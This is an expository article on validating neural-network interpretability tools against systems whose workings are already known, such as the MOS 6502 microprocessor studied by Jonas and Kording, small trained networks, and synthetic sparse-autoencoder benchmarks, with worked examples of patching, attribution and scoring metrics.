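# Biological circuits with known function as ground truth for validating interpretability tools

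## What it means to check an interpretability tool against a known answer

Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. An artificial neural network acquires its internal settings by training on data, so nobody writes down the steps it follows and researchers have to work them out. Neuroscientists have the same task with brains, and the two fields share many tools. Researchers can test a tool on a system that people already understand by other means, such as a motion-detecting circuit in the retina, the nerve cells that set the rhythm of a crab's stomach, a microprocessor, or a small artificial network with a mechanism deliberately built into it. They treat that existing understanding as the ground truth and score the tool's output against it.

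Such checks matter because an interpretability tool returns an answer for any network, including one with nothing in it to find, so a convincing answer is weak evidence of a true one. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. It picked out spots in the fish's brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false alarms from AI, in which several major families of tools have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its own demonstration fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones by the model's internal activity.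 The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but the classifier had some success because random layers still pass along information about which words went in.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells through junctions called synapses, combines them and passes a signal on. Its artificial counterpart, a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The number it produces for a particular network input is its activation. The activations in one layer form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

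A feature is a property of the input, or of the system's state, that a network represents internally, such as an edge in an image, the fact that a text is in French, or the direction an animal is facing. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a given computation.

Many units respond to several unrelated features, and superposition may be part of the reason. A network uses superposition when it stores more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap. This causes interference, where a readout of one feature also picks up some of every overlapping feature that is present at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that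 a unit with mixed responses does not prove superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the units' own axes, every unit responds to both features even though the directions don't overlap.

### Ablation, patching, attribution and sparse autoencoders

Ablation, which biologists call lesioning, means removing a component, or replacing its signal, to see what changes. In an artificial network, the replacement is often zero or the component's average value over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, since a value of zero has no special meaning. Either way, a component that carries three kinds of information loses all three at once, and the experimenter cannot tell which loss caused the change.

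Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Both sentences are in English and state a location, so patching components that deal only with those facts has no effect. Repeating the procedure for every component maps where the model handles the difference between the two sentences.

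The map can be incomplete even if the experimenter makes no mistake. Call one input clean and the other corrupted. If the right answer needs two components at once, copying the clean activation of only one into the corrupted run restores nothing, so neither shows up. If either component suffices, corrupting one of them in the clean run breaks nothing, so the reverse experiment fails. Real language models have backup components that behave this way, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the results also depend on details of the procedure.

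Attribution methods give each input or component a score for its contribution to the output, usually from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in that input. The plain gradient fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input $x$:

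$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, $i$ is the index of one input, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores for all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

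Scores that add up can still be disputed. For a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. They also concede that no empirical test they could think of distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the network, so they argued from axioms.

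The sparse autoencoder is a feature-discovery method: it breaks recorded activity into candidate features without any labels for them. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$ of numbers, the latents, most of which are zero. A decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the average of

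$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that the total is lowest when there is one latent for each real feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that hope on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them, with some features far more common than others. Then they trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly the right number of latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. On a real language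 model, where nobody has a list of the true features, the researchers could have measured the variance explained but not the share of features recovered.

### Wiring, roles, variables and computations

A claim about a system can be about its wiring (which parts connect to which), the role of a part (what goes wrong without it), the variable a part represents, or the computation (the rule that turns inputs into outputs). These are separate pieces of knowledge, as a system of three units shows.

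Two light detectors, left and right, each have the value 1 when their lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Both connect to an output unit that becomes active when the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The wiring alone does not determine what the circuit computes. With a threshold of 1.5, the output unit needs both lamps to be on, while with a threshold of 0.5, either lamp is enough. Ablation can distinguish these cases, because removing the left detector while both lamps are on silences the output unit if the threshold is 1.5 but not if it is 0.5.

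If the output unit does fall silent, the experimenter knows that the left detector is necessary, but not what it represents, because removing a power supply with a constant value of 1 from the same position would have the same effect. Recording from the detector while switching the lamps on and off shows what it represents, and also that the output unit is active only when both lamps are on. These tests can't distinguish a unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold from one that multiplies them and is active whenever the product is above zero. Telling them apart requires brighter lamps. With the left lamp at 2 and the right one off, the sum is 2, which crosses the threshold, while the product is 0. Knowing the computation still doesn't reveal the wiring, because a circuit can multiply two numbers directly or through a longer chain of units that adds their logarithms.

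David Marr gave neuroscientists a coarser version of this division, separating what a system computes, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. We can know that it adds without knowing whether it adds in decimal or binary, or whether it uses gears or silicon.

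Researchers go wrong when they measure one of these things and claim another. If a classifier can read a feature from a network's activity, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence somewhere in the activity to an account that predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it. For circuits, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires an explanation to match the network at each internal step as well as in its final output. It also checks the whole chain, since small errors can compound from step to step. The type of known answer also limits which claims researchers can check. For example, a wiring diagram can show that a tool missed a connection, but not that it named the wrong variable.

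### How the scoring works

Suppose a system has ten components, and independent work has shown that four of them (A, B, D and G) form the circuit for some behaviour. The other six affect that behaviour only slightly. An interpretability tool then scores every component without using this information.

| Component | Tool's score | In the true circuit? | True rank of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | 2 |
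| B | 0.80 | yes | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | no | 10 |
| D | 0.60 | yes | 3 |
| E | 0.50 | no | 5 |
| F | 0.40 | no | 8 |
| G | 0.30 | yes | 4 |
| H | 0.20 | no | 7 |
| I | 0.10 | no | 6 |
| J | 0.05 | no | 9 |

The researcher picks a cutoff to turn the scores into a circuit. A cutoff of 0.45 selects A, B, C, D and E. Precision is the share of the selected components that belong to the circuit, which here is 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the circuit's components that were selected, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. A cutoff of 0.75 would select only A and B, raising precision to 1.00 but lowering recall to 0.50, so neither measure is enough on its own.

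AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a cutoff. The curve plots the share of the circuit found against the share of outsiders included at every cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a random member of the circuit scores higher than a random outsider. Here, the 4 members and 6 outsiders form 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six outsiders, D outscores five and G outscores three, so the member scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

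Rank correlation can be used when the known answer includes an order of importance. Spearman's version takes the difference $d$ between each component's rank in the known answer and its rank from the tool, and computes $1 - 6\sum d^2/\big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With $n = 10$ and squared differences that sum to 76, the tool scores 0.54. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from C, the least influential component, which the tool ranked third. In the AUROC, the same mistake puts only two of the 24 pairs in the wrong order.

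These figures need to be compared with what chance would give. Picking five of the ten components at random finds two members of the circuit on average, for a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.50. About a quarter of the possible selections (66 of 252) do at least as well as the tool. The AUROC is stronger evidence, since random orderings reach 0.83 only about 6% of the time. Still, ten components are too few to distinguish a decent tool from a lucky one with much confidence, which is a problem when the best-understood circuits are small.

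Checking features takes an extra step because latents come in no particular order. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite of artificial activity with known features, pairs latents one to one with true features to maximize total similarity, then averages the similarity of the pairs.

A tool can also be compared with a version of itself that is left partly random. Korznikov and colleagues did this on a real language model, comparing fully trained sparse autoencoders with ones that had some parts held at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a verbal description predicts a latent's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's behaviour. Researchers rely on tests like these because they do not know a language model's true features. Chanin audited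 six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and rejected two. At some settings, both gave sparse autoencoders lower scores as training went on, and one gave scores that tended to fall as true quality rose on artificial data.

### From a broken radio to a call for benchmarks

The idea of testing methods on a solved problem is older than these tools. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Lazebnik asked why more than 23,000 papers on a single protein had only made its function more mysterious. A mathematics teacher had once recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik imagined colleagues repairing an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

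The biologists begin by sorting the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time from working radios until someone finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds a different indispensable part and shows that the radio plays without the rod. The two sides disagree until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio needs. The biologists end up with a full list of parts, connections and effects of removal. The list is enough to replace a burnt-out component, but it is little help if several components are out of tune, because a part's appearance and connections don't show how it is tuned.

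Lazebnik's essay is a satire, and he ran no experiment, though two researchers later tried a real version on a microprocessor. Its serious point is that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. Failure on a known system is therefore strong evidence against a tool, but success doesn't show that the tool would work on a larger system.

AI researchers came to want a similar check after some of their own explanations proved false. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and they call for benchmarks that compare explanations with ground truth. For real language models, the nearest substitute for ground truth is a circuit that earlier researchers worked out by hand. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual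 Decomposition* (2024) uses such circuits to calculate its AUROC scores. Researchers usually check these circuits by ablation and patching, so a new tool that matches them may only be reproducing their errors. Circuits that researchers deliberately build into a model avoid this problem, and the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) perfectly recovered two of them, with 10 and 15 connections.

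Sharkey and colleagues also ask which network could play the role in interpretability that the fruit fly plays in biology, as a cheap, representative subject that many groups study in depth. They warn that work on toy networks may favour methods that fail on realistic ones. Animal circuits partly address this concern because nobody designed them to suit a tool, and biologists have studied some of them for decades with microscopes, electrodes and genetic methods. However, much of the resulting knowledge comes from lesions and recordings, which closely resemble the interpretability techniques being tested. Before using a biological circuit to validate a tool, researchers need to check how biologists established its function and whether their methods could have led to the same mistakes as the tool.

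## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

A microprocessor avoids this problem because engineers designed it and know how it works without relying on lesions or recordings. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated one as if it were a brain, running standard neuroscience analyses on it and comparing the results with what engineering students learn about such chips. This turned Lazebnik's satire about the radio into a real experiment. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that they needed a system people already understand because neuroscientists need the right data to tell whether an analysis method is useful, but need a method they trust to tell whether their data are useful.

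### The chip and the three games

The chip was the MOS 6502, which came out in 1975. It and a nearly identical version powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. The Visual6502 team dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires, partly with software and partly by hand. This gave them the chip's equivalent of a connectome, a list of 3,510 transistors and all their connections. They couldn't photograph one layer, so they inferred another 1,018 supporting transistors from the rest of the circuit. A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one determines whether current can flow between the other two.

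The team used the list to write a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording used a faster version to run three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they called the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game, or more than 250 frames. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the team had not yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

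### What a correct account contains

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include the registers, which each hold one byte, and the arithmetic logic unit, which does operations such as addition. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers, the decoder's signals connect those registers to the arithmetic logic unit, and the result goes into a register. A later instruction may copy the result to memory.

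Each part of the microprocessor consists of smaller parts. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders. A one-bit adder takes two bits and a carry from the previous column. It outputs a sum bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and a new carry, which is 1 if at least two of them are. Each one-bit adder is built from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. Engineers therefore know the chip's wiring, the roles of its parts, the variables those parts represent and the computation it performs.

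Each game is a list of instructions in memory, not part of the chip, and the same transistors carry out all three lists. Jonas and Kording hoped that the analyses would lead towards the description above, in which parts are made up of smaller parts. They judged how much of this description each method helped them recover, but did not calculate a score.

### Results that misled

Jonas and Kording first lesioned the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on. They counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first frame. Of these lesions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) The 186 transistors that stopped only one game carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use. A researcher who knew nothing about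 the chip might see that *Donkey Kong* was the only game that could not start without some of them, and wrongly infer that those transistors specialize in it.

Lesions that had no visible effect could also be misleading. If a transistor normally stays on while the game starts, forcing it on will seem harmless, whatever the transistor does later. Lesioning one part at a time also hides interactions. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) used a small game-playing network to compare single lesions with a method that averages a part's contribution over many combinations of lesions. The two methods ranked the parts very differently. In one case, cutting a single connection harmed the network's play, but cutting a second one as well restored it. The chip has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors that could interact this way, and Jonas and Kording tested none of them.

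Jonas and Kording next looked for transistors that respond to particular stimuli. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Neuroscientists call this plot a tuning curve and often use it to infer what a neuron represents. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five examples and knew that none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

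Some brain recordings pick up the combined activity of many cells. Jonas and Kording imitated them by averaging the switching of neighbouring transistors, then calculated how strongly each average fluctuated at each frequency. The strength roughly followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to a fixed power of the frequency, and some regions had rhythms of their own. Neuroscientists often take a power law as a sign that a network has organized itself into a critical state, on the border between order and disorder, and rhythms as clues to how regions communicate. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation, and the idea of a critical state makes little sense.

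The last of these analyses was Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. To find out whether region $X$ influences region $Y$, the analyst fits two models of $Y$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k Y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k X_{t-k} + \varepsilon'_t$$

The first predicts $Y$ at time $t$ from its own last $p$ values, and the second also uses the last $p$ values of $X$. The letters $a$, $a'$ and $b$ stand for fitted coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the prediction errors. The strength of the link is

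$$F_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon')}$$

This is zero if $X$ doesn't help, and 0.22 if adding $X$ reduces the variance of the error from 1 to 0.8. Jonas and Kording used 20 past values and a conditional version of the test, in which both models also include the past of the other recorded regions. This prevents a false link between $X$ and $Y$ when a third recorded region drives both, but an unrecorded region can still create one.

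They applied the test to the averaged activity of five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which store facts about recent results), the registers and the accumulator (the register that receives the arithmetic unit's results). It correctly identified the decoder's influence on the status bits and the registers' influence on the accumulator. But it also reported communication between the two parts of the decoder during *Donkey Kong*, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*. Unlike the mistake of inferring a *Donkey Kong* transistor from the lesions, a missed link can't be corrected by interpreting the results more carefully.

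### Results that were true but explained little

To analyse the wiring, Jonas and Kording grouped transistors with similar patterns of connections, using a method they had developed to find types of neurons. They applied it to the part of the chip containing three of the registers. One group consisted of transistors that store a bit from one tick of the clock to the next. Two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another controlled whether the registers read from or write to a shared set of wires. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so these groups are not the equivalent of cell types. They were quite good as a rough guide to the transistors' roles, but they didn't show how the roles combine to execute an instruction.

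The correlations between transistors were less informative. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model of 64 independent switches was bad at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong collective activity in neurons, and they hope to learn from it something about how neurons interact. But transistors produce very similar statistics, even though they interact in a simple way that engineers fully understand.

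The analysis closest to a feature-discovery method was non-negative matrix factorization. It starts from a table $X$ of activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step, and looks for two smaller tables whose product approximates it:

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \lVert X - WH \rVert_2^2$$

The factorization minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $X$ and $WH$. With six components, the six columns of $W$ show how strongly each transistor belongs to each component, and the six rows of $H$ show how active each component is over time. No entry can be negative, so the components add without canceling each other. A sparse autoencoder does something similar with far more components, only a few of which are active at once.

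Jonas and Kording ran the factorization on 100,000 time steps and compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third matched the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. The method therefore found real variables without any labels. However, the researchers chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the clearest of 150 possible matches. Without the list of known signals, they would have had six unnamed patterns, and even the correct names reveal little about how the chip processes information. A benchmark that rewards a method for any match with a known variable would still give these components a good score.

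### Whether the test was fair

Jonas and Kording suggest that current methods may not lead to an understanding of the brain "regardless of the amount of data". The simulator in their experiment produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, but all of the data came from three games starting up. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that more data from these games would not show what the chip does when it executes one instruction rather than another.

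The researchers acknowledge this. They say that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Kording's slides for a talk in 2016, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, propose a remedy for most of the analyses:

- For lesions, run targeted instructions, and activate transistors as well as inactivating them.
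- For tuning curves, run many programs and relate each transistor's activity to the instructions instead of to the screen.
- For matrix factorization, record far more varied states and use a nonlinear method.
- For the wiring, use an algorithm that looks for a hierarchy of parts.

For Granger causality and the spectra, the slide says "No idea!"

The methods were also basic. Jonas and Kording describe them as classic tools that graduate students learn, and say they were testing naive use of these tools. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulating small groups of parts. An experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour is clear, then do the same with a few transistors to identify a logic gate, and then with a group of gates to identify an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, this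 might produce an account that an engineer would accept. Choosing the groups is difficult in the brain because, as Benster notes, nobody knows whether it divides into modules like the chip's known gates and adders.

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't show that a whole field with decades to develop special tools would also fail. He also said that neuroscience needs theory more than data, as astronomy did before Newton. Jonas and Kording agree on the need for theory, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contains them.

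Other critics rejected the comparison with the brain. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). In the same article, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike computers, brains respond variably and have backup circuits that can take over from damaged ones. Evolution shaped the brain, while a small team designed the chip. In the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program.

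Sejnowski's first two differences make brains harder to study than chips, so they don't support the methods. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that because their chip has one type of transistor, behaves identically every time and allows any experiment, a method that fails on it has little chance of working on a brain. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question session, Jonas added that the brain's ability to recover from damage is the biggest problem in interpreting lesions, and that the chip has nothing like it.

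Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. If the games are stored outside the chip, a search for parts of the chip that specialize in a game can't succeed. A brain stores what it has learned in its own connections, so such a search makes more sense there. One participant in the question session said that lesions in monkeys can impair reaching but not grasping, which seems to reveal something about what the damaged area does. Jonas replied that the chip could in principle run any program, but accepted that the study had used a limited set of behaviours. This is a reason to discount the *Donkey Kong* transistors as evidence against lesion studies, but not to discount the failure of Granger causality, which gave wrong results about the chip's own parts.

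Jonas said in the session that many neuroscientists tended to accept the study's criticisms of other methods but call it unfair to the method they used themselves. A theoretical paper, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), cites the study as evidence that researchers need a formal definition of understanding a circuit. Without one, two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether a method had failed.

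### A rerun with scores

Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the analysis to much larger chip designs. The main follow-up, Wang and Kording's *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), used the 6502 again and examined which transistors affect which others. Wang and Kording established the ground truth by changing the state of one transistor at a time in the simulator and recording which others changed within half a clock tick. They repeated this at 320 moments, then tested whether various methods could infer the effects from recordings of the undisturbed chip.

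Three of the methods were familiar from neuroscience and statistics: correlation, Granger causality and mutual information, which measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about another. The fourth, VAR-LiNGAM, infers causes with a linear model that relies on the noise having a particular kind of distribution. The fifth was a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Wang and Kording trained it on pairs of transistors from one half of the chip, giving it the right answer for each pair, and tested all five methods on pairs from the other half.

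Real links are rare. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, which makes the AUROC misleading. Suppose that 1% of the unrelated pairs score higher than every real one. The AUROC is then 0.99, but some 357 false links come ahead of the 300 real ones. Wang and Kording therefore also used average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the ranking from the top, notes the precision each time a real link appears, and averages these values. Random scores would give about 0.01 here. The figures are averages over five stretches of *Donkey Kong*:

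| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Trained transformer | 0.97 | 0.48 |

The standard methods did far better than chance, but their rankings contain many more false links than real ones. One reason is that correlation and mutual information are the same in both directions, so they can't distinguish a cause from its effect. A linear model can also miss real links, such as those between an adder's two input bits and its sum bit. Without a carry, the sum bit is 1 when exactly one input bit is 1. The two inputs together determine it, but if they are random, neither alone is correlated with it.

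The transformer did almost as well on *Pitfall* and *Space Invaders*, scoring 0.44 and 0.49 in average precision without training on either game. This shows that the recordings contain information the standard methods miss. But the transformer had to be trained on many correct answers from the same chip, which a neuroscientist would first have to obtain by experiment. It also identifies only influences between pairs, and even a complete list would not explain what an adder does.

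In Wang and Kording's interventions, changing one particular transistor affected many others at one moment, but few or almost none at two earlier moments. A lesion at a single moment could therefore make the same part look crucial or irrelevant, depending on the moment. Their own ground truth may also be incomplete, because changing one transistor at a time can miss an influence that another transistor can replace.

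No one seems to have published a test of sparse autoencoders or activation patching on the chip. Such a test would be informative because the simulator allows any intervention and the 25 known signals could serve as a partial list of true features.

### How interpretability researchers use the study

Interpretability researchers mostly cite the study as a warning. The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* applies the study's question to language models. In an online exchange about standards of evidence, one researcher argued that most of machine learning can tolerate weak statistics because public benchmarks eliminate bad ideas, while interpretability has no such check. The analyses of the 6502 had produced plausible stories that missed how the chip works, and the researcher thought that neat clusters and heat maps from AI models could mislead in the same way.

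Another participant, who had helped build the interpretability benchmark InterpBench for this purpose, asked why the field doesn't simply require tests on systems with known answers, as Jonas and Kording recommend. The first researcher supported such work but doubted that it would settle the matter. People can't be sure that a test network trained in a realistic way learned the algorithm they expected. Forcing it to learn a particular algorithm may make the training so unusual that the network no longer resembles the ones they care about. A high score on the benchmark would be useful evidence, but researchers would still need to look for ways they could be fooling themselves.

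The 6502 avoids both difficulties because engineers know what it does and built it to run programs, not to test an interpretability tool. However, its designers gave each register and gate a specific function, whereas training can produce features that overlap and are spread across many units. A tool meant to separate such features needs to be tested on a system that learned them.

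## Small and trained artificial networks as test subjects

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay proposes trying the analysis tools of neuroscience on artificial networks trained to do a task, to find out which tools lead to understanding. Lindsay notes that scientists repeat experiments to check a finding but seldom check whether a tool is useful. A tool can also look better than it is if scientists don't publish the analyses that produced no insight.

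### Why a trained network is a suitable subject

A tool only needs data that satisfy its assumptions. Lindsay doesn't claim that artificial networks work like brains. Applying the same analysis to two species performing the same task would still be useful if it showed that they use different mechanisms, and the same is true of applying it to a brain and an artificial network.

The main practical advantage of artificial networks is that researchers can record every unit, change any connection and intervene during training. When an analysis of a brain leaves something unexplained, researchers can blame a region they didn't record or a chemical signal they didn't measure. When this happens in a fully recorded artificial network, either the analysis is inadequate or no simple explanation exists. Lindsay accepts that there may be no simple explanation, but expects that some description will be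 shorter than a list of all the weights.

Unlike the microprocessor, artificial networks also share basic properties with brains. Their units add up weighted inputs, and many units work in parallel. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, have a design based on cells in the cat's visual cortex, and they can predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. But most artificial networks respond identically each time they get the same input, so they are poor subjects for tools that study random variation shared between neurons. They also don't naturally produce the brain's rhythms.

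Lindsay treats it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, although this seems to disqualify the network as a test. An analyst who knows the right answer may steer the analysis towards it and then credit the tool. People who construct test data also tend to build in the simple mechanisms they expect, which favours tools that can find only those. Finding a mechanism that nobody had thought of would be stronger evidence that a tool works.

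Jonas and Kording could have steered their matrix factorization in this way, because they tuned it by hand and already knew the chip's signals. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) describes a related fault, in which circular reasoning makes existing knowledge look like a discovery. He estimates that it has affected more than three thousand studies. Analysts can prevent steering by fixing every setting before they see the answer. Lindsay's point about the choice of test system is harder to answer, because fixing the settings doesn't help if the system contains only simple mechanisms.

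### Experiments as a substitute for a known answer

Lindsay would check a tool by experiment instead. The researcher uses the tool to explain the network, derives a prediction from the explanation, and alters the network to test the prediction. Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels: nothing interpretable, an intuition too vague to act on, a clear idea for a new experiment, and an idea that the experiment confirms. Researchers would choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every result.

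Lindsay gives the hypothetical example of a network that classifies handwritten digits despite several types of visual noise. The tool being tested, demixed principal component analysis, looks for a few patterns of activity that each vary with the digit or with the noise, but not with both. If it finds them, the researcher removes the noise patterns from a layer's activity. This should raise accuracy, and if it does, the tool gets the top grade.

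A confirmed prediction supports an explanation only against rivals that predict something else. Here, higher accuracy would show that the removed patterns were interfering, but not how the network recognizes a digit. A tool could also identify the noise patterns correctly and still fail the test, because removing them would change nothing if later layers already filtered them out. Since nobody has a list of what there was to find, the researcher can't calculate recall.

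*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* sets a stricter standard for understanding a system. A researcher must be able to use a short description of the system, rather than a complete simulation, to work out a minimal set of changes that would give it some other desired behaviour. The paper proves that no general procedure can do this for every system, though it is possible for some simple ones.

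Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau argued for such tests again in 2023. In their abstract, quoted in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, they ask what the tests would reveal about artificial networks, brains and, most importantly, the tools.

### Selective units and what they do

Neuroscientists have often looked for the stimulus a neuron responds to most strongly and inferred that the neuron is important for processing that stimulus. Lindsay cites five studies of artificial networks, including *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), as evidence that selectivity matters much less than neuroscientists have assumed. Strong selectivity can even be associated with worse performance.

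*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing selective units from a late layer of an image classifier made the network worse at recognizing the units' preferred category but better at recognizing the others. Removing some of these units improved the network's overall performance.

The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that Lindsay's team found units that were active only when certain objects were present. When the team traced the flow of information, it found that these units did not contribute to the network's overall ability to identify objects. The article also describes an experiment in which ablation did reveal specialized units. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognize 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities.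 Disabling some units damaged either face recognition or object recognition but not both, while damage to an early layer harmed both equally. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise treats selectivity and causal contribution as separate questions.

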